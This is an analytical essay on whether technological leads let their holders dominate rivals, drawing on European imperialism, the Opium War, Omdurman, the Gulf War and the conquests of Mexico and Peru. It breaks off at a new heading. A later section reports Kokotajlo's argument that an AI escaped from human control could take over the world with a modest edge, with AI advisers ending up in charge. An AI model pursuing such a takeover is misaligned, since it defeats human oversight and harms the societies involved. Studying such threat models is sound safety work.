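# Technological leads used against rivals: what history shows about whether powerful technology concentrates power, and how far it applies to AI

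## The question and how historical cases can answer it

Historians and scholars of international relations have long asked whether better technology gives its holder power over everyone else, and two of the best-known cases point in opposite directions. In both, one side had weapons that its rivals could not match. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. About two years later, he and his local allies captured the Aztec capital, and the Spanish ended up ruling the people they had fought. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor set up a world government under its own control.

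### Leads, diffusion and power

A technological lead is a capability that one party has and its rivals lack. The party can be a state, a company or a band of adventurers, and the capability need not be a weapon. The marine chronometer was a clock for finding a merchant ship's longitude. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), recounts how it also exposed countries to European navies that had never been able to threaten them before.

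One can measure a lead by time, meaning how long rivals need to match it, or by effect, meaning what the leader can do that rivals cannot prevent. The two measures can give different results. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an early paper on arms races in AI, list the years in which the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. By time, the American lead over the Soviet Union was four years. They also point out that a state slightly behind in drone warfare can still deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones, so a lead in drones might last for years and have little effect on the balance between major powers. In a field that moves very fast, a few months could matter a great deal, so a figure in years means little unless one also knows how much changed in that time.

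Technological leads usually end through diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by trade, copying, theft or independent invention. The dates when the Soviet Union and Britain acquired nuclear weapons already reflect some diffusion, because Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and British scientists had formally taken part in it.

Power concentration is a rise in the share of important decisions that a few actors control. It can happen among states or inside one society, and one can occur without the other. Nineteenth-century Britain, for example, gained an empire while extending the vote to more of its own men. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme case as a handful of people making all the important decisions. The world is far from that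 today. By Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, though almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

Hadshar also gives two older examples of technology shifting power. The printing press helped shift it from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists and towards the countries that industrialised. But power can shift to a new group without becoming more concentrated. There may well have been more merchants than bishops, for example. Seizing one institution also doesn't count as concentration in Hadshar's sense, because even the strongest government doesn't make all the important decisions.

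### Being able to dominate, and dominating

In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The other advantages can include allies, money and organisation. An actor could have this capacity and never create a singleton, which is Bostrom's word for the outcome. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy.

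Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that willingness should instead be part of the definition, because a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. A plague that killed 99% of humanity might serve a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy. This definition is sensible for forecasting, but it prevents us from using history to learn whether those who gain a lead use it. If unused leads do not count as leads, the answer is always yes by definition, and the American case is excluded from the evidence.

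History can also offer only smaller cases, because nobody has ever dominated the whole world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) suggested researching when anyone had gained a decisive advantage on a smaller scale. In the comments, a reader named Joshua Fox offered the Spanish in sixteenth-century America as an example. Another reader objected that the Spanish had certainly won, but that winning did not show they had held a decisive advantage. The objection is logically right, since a conqueror may have been lucky. Likewise, a state that never attempted conquest may have been capable of it. Showing that a state had a decisive advantage therefore takes other evidence, such as the numbers on each side, their weapons and what the weaker party could do in return.

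The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. The ability to destroy every rival does not by itself let anyone govern them or prevent them from retaliating later.

### Four claims inside one

"Technology concentrates power" sounds like a single claim, but it contains four:

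1. The lead gives its holder a real advantage over rivals.
2. The holder uses that advantage against them.
3. The use succeeds.
4. The result lasts.

These four are the test for every case that follows. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

An impressive technology can be of little practical use, at least for a while. Factory owners at first simply replaced a central source of mechanical power with electricity, and Pruet and colleagues suspect that today's AI may be in a similar position. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the military absorbs it.

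Holders of a real advantage often don't attack with it, and some sell it instead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, argues that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it to society at large, because it is more useful when deployed more widely. Grace similarly argues that a lone inventor of writing would probably have been foolish to hoard it in order to seize power. Holders who could attack also have other reasons not to. Ben Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's book, mentions the human and moral harm, the danger that one's own side will split, and caution. States rarely risk all their territory for a chance to enlarge it by a tenth.

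Attacks by the better-armed side can also fail. After Francisco Pizarro's Spaniards took Peru, Inca rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements despite the Spaniards' horses and steel, but the rebels could not retake their capital.

The last claim is about the result of a lead, which is easily confused with the lead itself. The online article *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which introduces a RAND report of the same name, observes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded. Yet Spain held Mexico for three centuries, long after horses and guns had stopped being a novelty there. A short lead can have lasting results if its holder uses it to gain land, establish institutions or disarm rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something similar with AI, with countries or companies at the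 frontier turning a temporary advantage into a permanent one by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. The RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), makes a similar distinction in economics, between temporary gains from being first and advantages that reinforce themselves.

Even if each of the four conditions held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the rest, all four would hold in only about one case in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). In real cases, though, the conditions are linked. An overwhelming advantage makes an attack more likely to work, and also more tempting because the attacker expects to lose less. This is a reason to expect very large leads to have different effects from moderate ones, not just somewhat stronger effects.

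### Why famous conquests are a biased sample

Most people know that Cortés conquered the Aztecs, but few could name an expedition that had better guns and sailed home with nothing, or a kingdom that was decades ahead in metalworking and lived peacefully beside its neighbours. People remember cases because of how they ended and then treat them as typical, which is a form of selection bias.

Looking only at famous conquests can badly mislead. Suppose that 100 parties in history held a clear lead over a rival and that ten of them conquered that rival. Someone who knows only those ten cases sees conquest follow a lead every time, when the true rate is one in ten. To judge whether the lead mattered, one also needs to know how often parties without a lead conquered their rivals. If that was also one in ten, the lead made no difference. Plenty of conquerors, including Alexander the Great and Genghis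 Khan, are not famous mainly for having better technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer who relies most on the conquistadors, answers this objection in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He says that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period are too many for coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he had no failures against comparable empires there to leave out. He had not heard of his third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, until the morning he began to write. He guessed from the other two that there must be more such stories, went looking, and found one.

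That is a better defence than most people who argue from history can offer, since a correct guess is some evidence. But he was looking for a success, so his search was unlikely to turn up failures. One reader of the essay suggested a possible failure. Europeans did not manage to conquer African states until the late nineteenth century, although by that reader's account many of those states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. If so, a comparable lead produced very little conquest in Africa for over three hundred years, and the sample should include those centuries.

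The bias can also understate the power of technology. When a lead is so plain that rivals give way without a fight, there is no battle to remember, and their concessions are easy to miss. Pimpale calls a weapon a public capability if its owner can reveal it and still use it, so that the threat alone may be enough. Statistical studies try to correct the bias by counting all the wars or states in some period, whatever became of them. Researchers working with single cases can at best ask the same four questions about failures and non-events as about conquests.

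### Why people who study AI turned to this history

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* concedes at the outset that superintelligence has never existed, so evidence about it has to come from similar things that have. Shulman and Armstrong were already taking this approach in 2011, using the nuclear arms race and the military effects of the Industrial Revolution. They worried about an intelligence explosion, which is fast, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the work of improving AI. A state only months ahead when one began could soon be many generations of technology ahead. Kokotajlo's essay followed in 2020, and he thinks its basic idea probably came from Fox's comment in the reading group.

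People who write about national strategy have since taken up the comparison. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote one proposal that likens a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They call the position behind it the dominance doctrine. As they describe it, the doctrine depends on all four claims: AI that does AI research opens a gap that rivals cannot close, the leader uses that gap to develop new weapons, the weapons neutralise its opponents easily, and no one can challenge the resulting order.

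Governments have begun to act on beliefs of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Rendall and his co-authors think such a race is dangerous, and they also report doubts about how much the winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a capable rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can catch up without repeating the work that produced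 them.

### Four readings of the record

People who have looked at these cases hold four different views. The first is that a large lead decides who rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology can do. Kokotajlo holds that a modest lead can be enough if it comes with skill in strategy and diplomacy. In a talk on the same material, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had written the essay to counter a simplistic model of how military takeovers work. Others think technology gets too much of the credit, and in the American cases they point above all to Old World disease. Christiano and *Decisive Economic Advantage* argue that leads normally erode as the technology spreads.

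These views are largely about different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo differ over how big an advantage has to be. Those who stress disease doubt that the advantage came from technology. Someone who thinks nobody keeps a technological lead for long can still accept that the Spanish won because of their steel and horses.

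## The view that a large technological lead decides who rules

The growth of the European empires is the best evidence for this view. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010), the historian Daniel Headrick cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914. Over the same period, industrial countries developed ships, medicines and weapons that hardly anyone else had. People who think large leads are decisive believe the empires grew mainly because of these inventions.

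### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

Historians of empire used to argue mostly about motives. *Imperialism and War Technology*, which summarises a 1979 article by Headrick, lists the main ones proposed, including rivalry between states, naval strategy, pressure groups at home, and demand for raw materials and markets. But Europeans had wanted gold, converts and trade for centuries without getting far into Africa. In *The Tools of Empire*, Headrick (1981) argued that their means had changed more than their motives. The book covers the steamboats and quinine that got Europeans into a continent, then the guns they used to conquer it, and finally the communications, such as telegraph cables, that linked it to the home country.

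A sailing ship could seldom get far up a river against the current, so European naval power mostly ended near the coast. Steamboats could travel upstream, and they soon carried small cannons. CCCOnline's *Technology*, a textbook chapter, gives this as the origin of the word "gunboat". A gunboat could bring artillery to an inland city whose rulers had never had to consider attack by sea.

According to Saylor Academy's textbook *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies*, steamships and weapons were enough for Europeans to dominate Asia, but in Africa they first had to deal with malaria. Army returns for 1817 to 1836 show that nearly half the British garrison in Sierra Leone died every year, and no government could hold much territory with such losses. The textbook credits British expeditions in 1841 with discovering that a daily dose of quinine, a drug from the bark of a South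 American tree, prevents the disease. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* spent months on the Niger with a crew taking quinine, and none of them died.

Guns also improved. A soldier with a muzzle-loading musket had to stand up to load it, fired two or three shots a minute, and was unlikely to hit a man 100 metres away. Breech-loading rifles, which European armies adopted in the 1860s, let soldiers load lying down and hit targets several times as far away. By the 1890s soldiers had magazine rifles that fired several shots before they needed reloading, and the Maxim machine gun fired around 600 rounds a minute.

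These tools were far more useful together than separately. Rifles are no use to an expedition that dies of fever, and healthy soldiers are not much use if they cannot get inland with their supplies. The historian D. K. Fieldhouse had asked why the critical period of imperialism came in the thirty years after 1880, and part of the answer is that Europeans did not have all the tools at once until then.

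Headrick also argues in *Imperialism and Technology* that the new firearms made expansion not only possible but cheap, easy and rapid, and that a technological advantage is itself a motive for imperialism. A minister who would never have paid for a ten-year war might agree to a six-month one. But Headrick calls technology a necessary explanation of nineteenth-century conquest and does not call it a sufficient one. This is a weaker claim than saying that technology decides who rules.

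### Gunpowder and the tournament between rulers

Europeans controlled a third of the world's land by 1800, which steam and quinine cannot explain. The usual technological explanation is the military revolution thesis, the claim that gunpowder warfare inside Europe gave Europeans the means to conquer elsewhere from about 1500. Its best-known statement is Geoffrey Parker's book *The Military Revolution* (1988).

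Parker's account begins with cannons that could knock down the tall, thin walls of medieval castles. Engineers in Italy responded with low, thick walls and angled bastions, which let the defenders' guns cover every approach. Attackers needed a much larger army and often months of siege to take a town with these walls, so rulers had to find the taxes and officials to support such campaigns. Infantry learned to fire in volleys, one rank after another, and shipbuilders mounted heavy guns along the sides of ocean-going ships. Overseas, Parker argues, a few hundred Europeans in a fort of the new type could hold out against a far larger army as long as their ships controlled the sea. The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects most of this account for the period before 1800.

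Even if Parker is right, we still need to explain why Europeans became best at using gunpowder when the Chinese invented it. In Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman recalls a reader pointing out that a book on the subject never gave the ultimate cause. Hoffman's own answer is a model in which war is a tournament.

Two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*, which might be land, glory or victory over heretics. A ruler who decides to fight pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and navy, and then chooses an amount of military resources, *z*. The first ruler's chance of winning is

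z₁ / (z₁ + z₂)

Each unit of resources costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂. These costs are partly political, since taxes can start revolts. Each ruler picks the amount of resources that maximizes the expected prize minus the cost of those resources. When both do this, the first ruler's chance of winning is c₂ / (c₁ + c₂), and together they use P / (c₁ + c₂) units of resources.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10, and each unit costs either ruler 1. Each uses 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15 and chooses to fight. Now suppose the second ruler's subjects resist taxes, and that ruler's cost per unit is 3. The first ruler would use 18.75 units and the second 6.25, giving them 75% and 25% chances of winning. The second ruler would expect 25 − 18.75 − 10 = −3.75, and so does better to stay at home. The first ruler then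 takes the prize without a war, and neither spends anything on fighting.

This matters because, in the model, each unit of resources spent on gunpowder weapons is another chance to find an improvement, and both sides adopt the best one before their next war. If each unit had a 1% chance of producing an improvement, the evenly matched rulers would find at least one in about 40% of their wars (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), while the mismatched pair would find none. Gunpowder technology therefore improves fastest where rulers of similar strength fight often, can raise money cheaply, and fight in ways that make guns useful.

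Western Europe met these conditions for centuries and China did not. A reviewer of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* on the economic history site EH.net found this part of the argument convincing. Chinese emperors collected little tax, and their main enemies were nomads, so they spent less on navies and did not invest steadily in gunpowder weapons. Early guns were also of limited use against horsemen on the steppe.

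Hoffman gives gunpowder technology a large role. In a History News Network interview, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he sets out to explain how Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. Headrick cites an estimate that more than half of that came after 1800, when Europeans had other advantages as well. Hoffman's model is better at explaining why Europe had a lead in guns than at showing how much of the world Europe conquered because of it. In the model, even a large lead doesn't guarantee victory. If both sides use the same resources and one side's weapons are ten times as effective, that side's chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%.

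### Two very one-sided wars

The First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, is the standard example of a country with industrial weapons fighting a large empire without them. It began when China tried to stop British merchants from selling opium. Two British frigates fought 29 Chinese vessels in an early naval clash at Chuanbi, near Canton, in November 1839. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, at least 15 Chinese died and one British sailor was wounded.

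The main British fleet arrived in June 1840 with 48 ships, including 16 warships with 540 guns and four armed steamers. It brought only about 4,000 fighting men to a country of several hundred million people. Reinforcements later raised the force to around 12,000 soldiers and sailors, and many of the soldiers were Indian.

One of those reinforcements was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that the East India Company had ordered from a Liverpool shipyard. It weighed 660 tons, had two paddle wheels and a flat bottom, and needed only six feet of water when fully loaded. It could enter water too shallow for large warships, and it could tow those warships into range of a fort in any wind. At the second battle of Chuanbi, on 7 January 1841, it landed about 600 Indian troops, bombarded the forts and blew up a war junk with a rocket. The fighting lasted an hour. The British captured two forts and had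 38 men wounded, while an estimated 500 or more Chinese died. According to The Victorian Web, the ship's captain scouted the landing place that May from which the British commander could take Canton.

An 1847 report to the British government put British combat losses for the whole war at 69 killed and 451 wounded, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. The Chinese figure is a British guess, and Chinese officials were no more reliable, since they reported early defeats to the emperor as victories. But even if the estimate is far off, the casualties were extremely one-sided. Disease killed far more British troops than combat did. Their hospitals recorded 448 deaths in less than six months of 1840, over six times as many as combat caused in the entire war.

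The treaty of August 1842 gave Britain the five open ports, the island and the compensation that its foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, had demanded. Britain and other Western powers kept and extended the system of unequal treaties for about a century. Britain's technological lead was large enough to force terms on the Chinese government, but Britain never tried to replace that government, and the Qing dynasty went on ruling China until 1912.

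The battle of Omdurman is closer to full conquest. On 2 September 1898, outside the Sudanese capital, Herbert Kitchener commanded about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against some 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of an Islamic state founded in the 1880s. Kitchener had magazine rifles, artillery, dozens of Maxim guns and a flotilla of gunboats on the Nile. Many of the Khalifa's men had rifles, mostly old ones, and others fought with spears and swords. They attacked in daylight across an open plain, and most of those who fell were hundreds of metres from the British line. More than 10,000 of the Khalifa's men died, while Kitchener's army had 48 killed and around 400 wounded.

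About 20 of those 48 died when a British cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers, charged with lances and swords into a dry riverbed full of hidden infantry. For a few minutes the two sides fought with similar weapons, and the regiment's losses were heavy for its size. This suggests that firepower explains most of the difference in the rest of the battle.

But modern weapons alone had not been enough to win in Sudan before. In 1883 the same movement had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, even though that army had modern rifles, field guns and machine guns. Hicks's soldiers were badly trained, and they were lost and short of water when the attack came. Kitchener took two years over his advance and built a railway across the desert to supply it. His opponents were also less well armed than the Ethiopians who defeated an Italian army at Adwa in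 1896. Under these conditions, all four parts of the claim that technology concentrates power hold at Omdurman. Kitchener had a real advantage, he used it, he won, and Britain controlled Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until 1956.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The 1991 Gulf War is a better guide than colonial wars to what a technological lead does in a rivalry between modern states, because Iraq had a modern army and the losers of colonial wars did not. Iraq had thousands of tanks when a coalition led by the United States drove it out of Kuwait. Leopold Aschenbrenner relies on this case in *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*.

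In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences. The usual rule is that an attacker needs three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender, but the Coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 Coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 Coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He stresses that none of the technology was beyond comprehension. The Coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. He argues that if a lead of 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress can be this decisive, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be too, because AI might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

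In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) agrees that the result was extraordinary but thinks technology alone cannot explain it. By his figures, 240 of the Coalition's 795,000 troops died. That is fewer than one in 3,000, and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its very successful 1967 war. Every published forecast of Coalition losses was too high, and even the closest was three times the actual number.

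His evidence includes two comparisons. US Marines went into Kuwait mostly in tanks designed in the 1960s, without the thermal sights or advanced armour of the Army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American soldiers playing an enemy with Soviet-designed T-72s, the tank that Iraq's best units used, almost always beat units with the M1A1 in mock battles.

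Neither surrender nor poor Iraqi skill fully explains the coalition's low losses. Many conscripts at the border gave up, but Biddle estimates that at least 600 tanks in the better divisions fought back. Earlier armies had faced opponents about as unskilled and had lost soldiers at ten times the rate.

Biddle's own explanation is that new technology made old mistakes much more damaging. He examines the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, where a US cavalry regiment met a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground. The Iraqis had instead piled loose sand around theirs, which made each tank visible from thousands of metres away on the flat plain. American crews saw their shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks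 of bombing, its crews thought of tanks as dangerous places to be, so many of them ran to the air-raid shelters when the first shells landed. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles that day and destroyed one American one.

The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, simulated this battle on a computer and reran it under different conditions. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. Biddle reports the following losses.

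| Change from the real battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but stay behind piles of sand | about 2 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis receive a warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
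| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

Correcting two basic Iraqi errors turned an American victory with almost no losses into a disaster for the Americans, despite their better technology. It also cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. But the table gives Aschenbrenner's view some support too. Without thermal sights and air control, the Americans lost 40 vehicles even though the Iraqis made all their original mistakes. And correcting only one error barely helped the Iraqis. So a defender facing a large technological lead has to do nearly everything right, and few armies do. Biddle himself thinks Iraq's performance was typical of an important group of possible American opponents, but he objects that no country can choose how competent its enemies will be.

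This simulation covers one battle, and it bears more on the Coalition's casualties than on whether it won. The Coalition would very probably have retaken Kuwait from a better army too, but with many more deaths. It had a large enough force to do so. Biddle concludes that it clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre of war, although Aschenbrenner writes that it barely matched them in troops and tanks. After winning, the Coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

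If Biddle is right, a short AI lead would be most dangerous to rivals who are already badly organised. Superintelligence might bring skill as well as weapons, which would plausibly help the leader avoid mistakes of its own. But the Iraqi mistakes were elementary, and a rival with slightly older AI might well avoid similar ones.

### Leads that failed in mountains, forests and cities

Some of the strongest evidence against this view comes from Headrick. By the time he wrote *Power over Peoples*, he was wary of turning a finding about one century into a law of history, so he studied six centuries and included the failures. A reviewer for Connections finds a number of errors in his chapters on the early empires but considers him highly reliable on industrial technology. The reviewer also thinks the book complements his earlier book, which explains how better tools helped Western empires spread,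 by showing that those tools never guaranteed success.

The clearest comparison is between two wars Britain fought at the same time, in Afghanistan and China. In 1839, the year the fighting with China began, a British army from India marched into Afghanistan and occupied Kabul. In January 1842 about 16,000 soldiers and camp followers tried to retreat through the winter passes, and Afghan fighters and the cold killed most of them. That summer Britain defeated China with a force that had much the same weapons as the army in Afghanistan and, like it, included many Indian soldiers.

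In China the British could reach important targets by water. They took forts and ports and threatened to cut the north off from the richer south, until the emperor's officials signed a treaty. Afghanistan had no navigable river to Kabul and no single authority whose surrender would have ended the resistance. The French had a similar problem in Algeria, which they invaded in 1830 and conquered only with great difficulty. A Prussian general who went to observe the war was puzzled that the Algerians had no fortifications, no supply lines and no army whose defeat would decide it.

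In all the battles that best support the large-lead view, the side with superior weapons had targets it could hit, whether a fort on a river, a crowd on a plain or a tank behind a heap of sand. Where opponents could hide or move away, the same lead helped much less. *Imperialism and Technology* gives older examples. Portuguese ships dominated the open Indian Ocean, but European fleets suffered serious setbacks in coastal waters and narrow seas against the Ottomans, the Chinese and the Gulf Arab states. Spaniards with horses and steel took Mexico and Peru, but for centuries Europeans could not conquer the grasslands of North and South America.

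Aircraft seemed to offer a way to overcome difficult terrain. Italy, Britain, Spain and the United States used them in colonial campaigns between 1911 and 1936. After the Second World War, the technological gap became enormous, as France, the United States and the Soviet Union fought insurgents who had few defences against air attack. The insurgents still beat them on the ground, in mountains, forests, wetlands and cities. Headrick argues that air power often helped to lose wars, and that more power over nature does not necessarily bring power over people.

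None of these defeats endangered the stronger power. Vietnamese and Afghan fighters made occupation too hard to sustain, but they could not invade the United States or the Soviet Union. The losing governments also had less at stake than their opponents and chose not to use every weapon they had. So these defeats are mainly evidence that a technological lead does not let a country govern a hostile population, and much weaker evidence that it does not win battles between armies.

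A defender of the large-lead view can still say that these leads were in the wrong technology. Bombers could destroy almost any target once someone had found it, but their crews could not tell an insurgent from a farmer. This reply is reasonable if the defender can say in advance which technology is the right one, as Headrick could with quinine in Africa. Otherwise a lead counts as large enough only after the side that holds it has won. Aschenbrenner does name some candidates, since he expects that a dictator with superintelligence could control a population through mass surveillance, lie detection and millions of robotic police. An occupying power could presumably use the same tools abroad.

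## The view that a small force with a modest lead can take over a large society

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a much smaller lead than the Coalition had in the Gulf War can be enough for a small force to take over a large society. In a 2020 essay, he used the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early 1500s, to consider how strong an AI that had escaped human control would have to be to take over the world. He thought many people he respected greatly overestimated the strength required.

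They held that anyone taking over the world needs more power than the rest of the world combined. An AI would therefore have to start out as strong as a major state, or grow much faster than everybody else for a while. In a 2021 review of his own essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo calls one version of this "The China Argument": China is far more capable than any human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than any human to do so. He thinks a lot depends on whether the argument is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, put the chance of a full takeover at only 40%, even if a power-seeking AI had already escaped and done a trillion dollars of damage.

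Kokotajlo's argument against this has five steps:

1. Small groups have taken over very large societies within a few years.
2. They had better technology than the people they conquered, but not overwhelmingly better.
3. They also had better strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had more experience of this kind of conquest.
4. An AI could have advantages of about the same size over people.
5. So an AI could take over without starting out stronger than the rest of the world combined.

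Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone was not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them thoroughly and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He also stresses that the conquerors were handicapped by knowing very little about the places they invaded and by spending much of the time fighting one another.

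He thinks the AI equivalent of steel and horses could be fairly ordinary software, such as better programs for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers or writing propaganda. He pictures a conflict between groups of people rather than between humans and robots. One group with AI advisers might defeat the others, and the advisers might turn out to be in charge by the end.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

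Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, says Cortés started with about 400 soldiers against an Aztec Empire of about 6 million people. But the empire was a network of cities that paid tribute to the capital, Tenochtitlan, and many of them resented it. The Totonacs, who were among the first people Cortés met on the coast, joined him for that reason.

Tlaxcala, an independent state inland, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. Its army fought Cortés for about two weeks in September 1519 and came close to exhausting his force but could not destroy it. The Tlaxcalan leaders then decided that the Spaniards would be more useful as allies. Several thousand Tlaxcalan soldiers went with Cortés to Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital of over 200,000 people, which he entered on 8 November. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him as a guest. Within about a week Cortés took Moctezuma hostage,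 and for the next few months he tried to rule through him.

This arrangement collapsed in the spring of 1520. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, beat the new arrivals in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, the deputy he had left in the capital, mistook a religious festival for a revolt. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, Alvarado killed thousands of people, which provoked an actual revolt. Cortés got back into the city, where the Aztecs soon besieged him. Accounts differ on whether Moctezuma died from a stone thrown by one of his own subjects or was killed by the Spaniards. Around the end of June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fled along a causeway at night, and hundreds of Spaniards and many more Tlaxcalans died.

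The Aztecs had beaten a Spanish army that had horses, steel, guns and over a thousand men. Tlaxcala could probably have finished off the survivors, but it sheltered them. Smallpox had arrived with the force from Cuba, possibly carried by an enslaved man, and it spread inland that year. In Tenochtitlan it killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac.

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 80,000 to 200,000 native soldiers. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 soldiers and 400 boats. Cortés also had 13 small sailing warships, which a Spanish shipwright had built in Tlaxcala and thousands of porters had carried in pieces over the mountains to the lake around the city. The ships stopped food from reaching the island while the army fought its way in along the causeways. The city fell on 13 August, after almost three months.

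### Peru, from 1532

The Inca Empire was much larger, and Pizarro began with even fewer men. According to Osprey Publishing's *Cuzco 1536–37*, he had 169 men and 69 horses, and the empire stretched for 2,500 miles. He also arrived at an unusually good time for an invader. A few years earlier, an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements further north, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. According to the historian Si Sheppard, an elder son, Huascar, succeeded to the throne in the capital, Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, stayed in the north, where he had been campaigning with his father. The two fought a three-year civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro approached.

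Atahualpa knew that the Spaniards were coming and let them through the mountains. On 16 November 1532 he came to meet them in Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and left his army outside the town. The Spaniards had hidden in the buildings around the square. They fired their few guns, charged on horseback, killed a large part of his retinue and captured him. None of the Spaniards died. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes the ambush as only one part of a conquest that also depended on local alliances, disease and the Inca civil war.

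Atahualpa went on giving orders from captivity for about eight months. His subjects obeyed and collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. His army did not attack, probably because an attack would have got him killed. The Spaniards executed him anyway in July 1533 and marched on Cuzco, with help from people who had their own reasons to want his generals beaten. Cartwright (2016), in *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, notes that the Incas had poorly integrated the peoples they conquered, some of whom were keen to rebel. Huascar's supporters in Cuzco had just lost a war to Atahualpa and at first welcomed the Spaniards.

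Pizarro installed Huascar's half-brother Manco as emperor. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native allies in Cuzco for most of a year. The Spaniards held the city, but the last independent Inca state survived in the forest at Vilcabamba until 1572. Pizarro seized the ruler in one afternoon and reached the capital in about a year, but the Spanish took forty years to control the whole empire.

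### What steel and horses did, and what allies did

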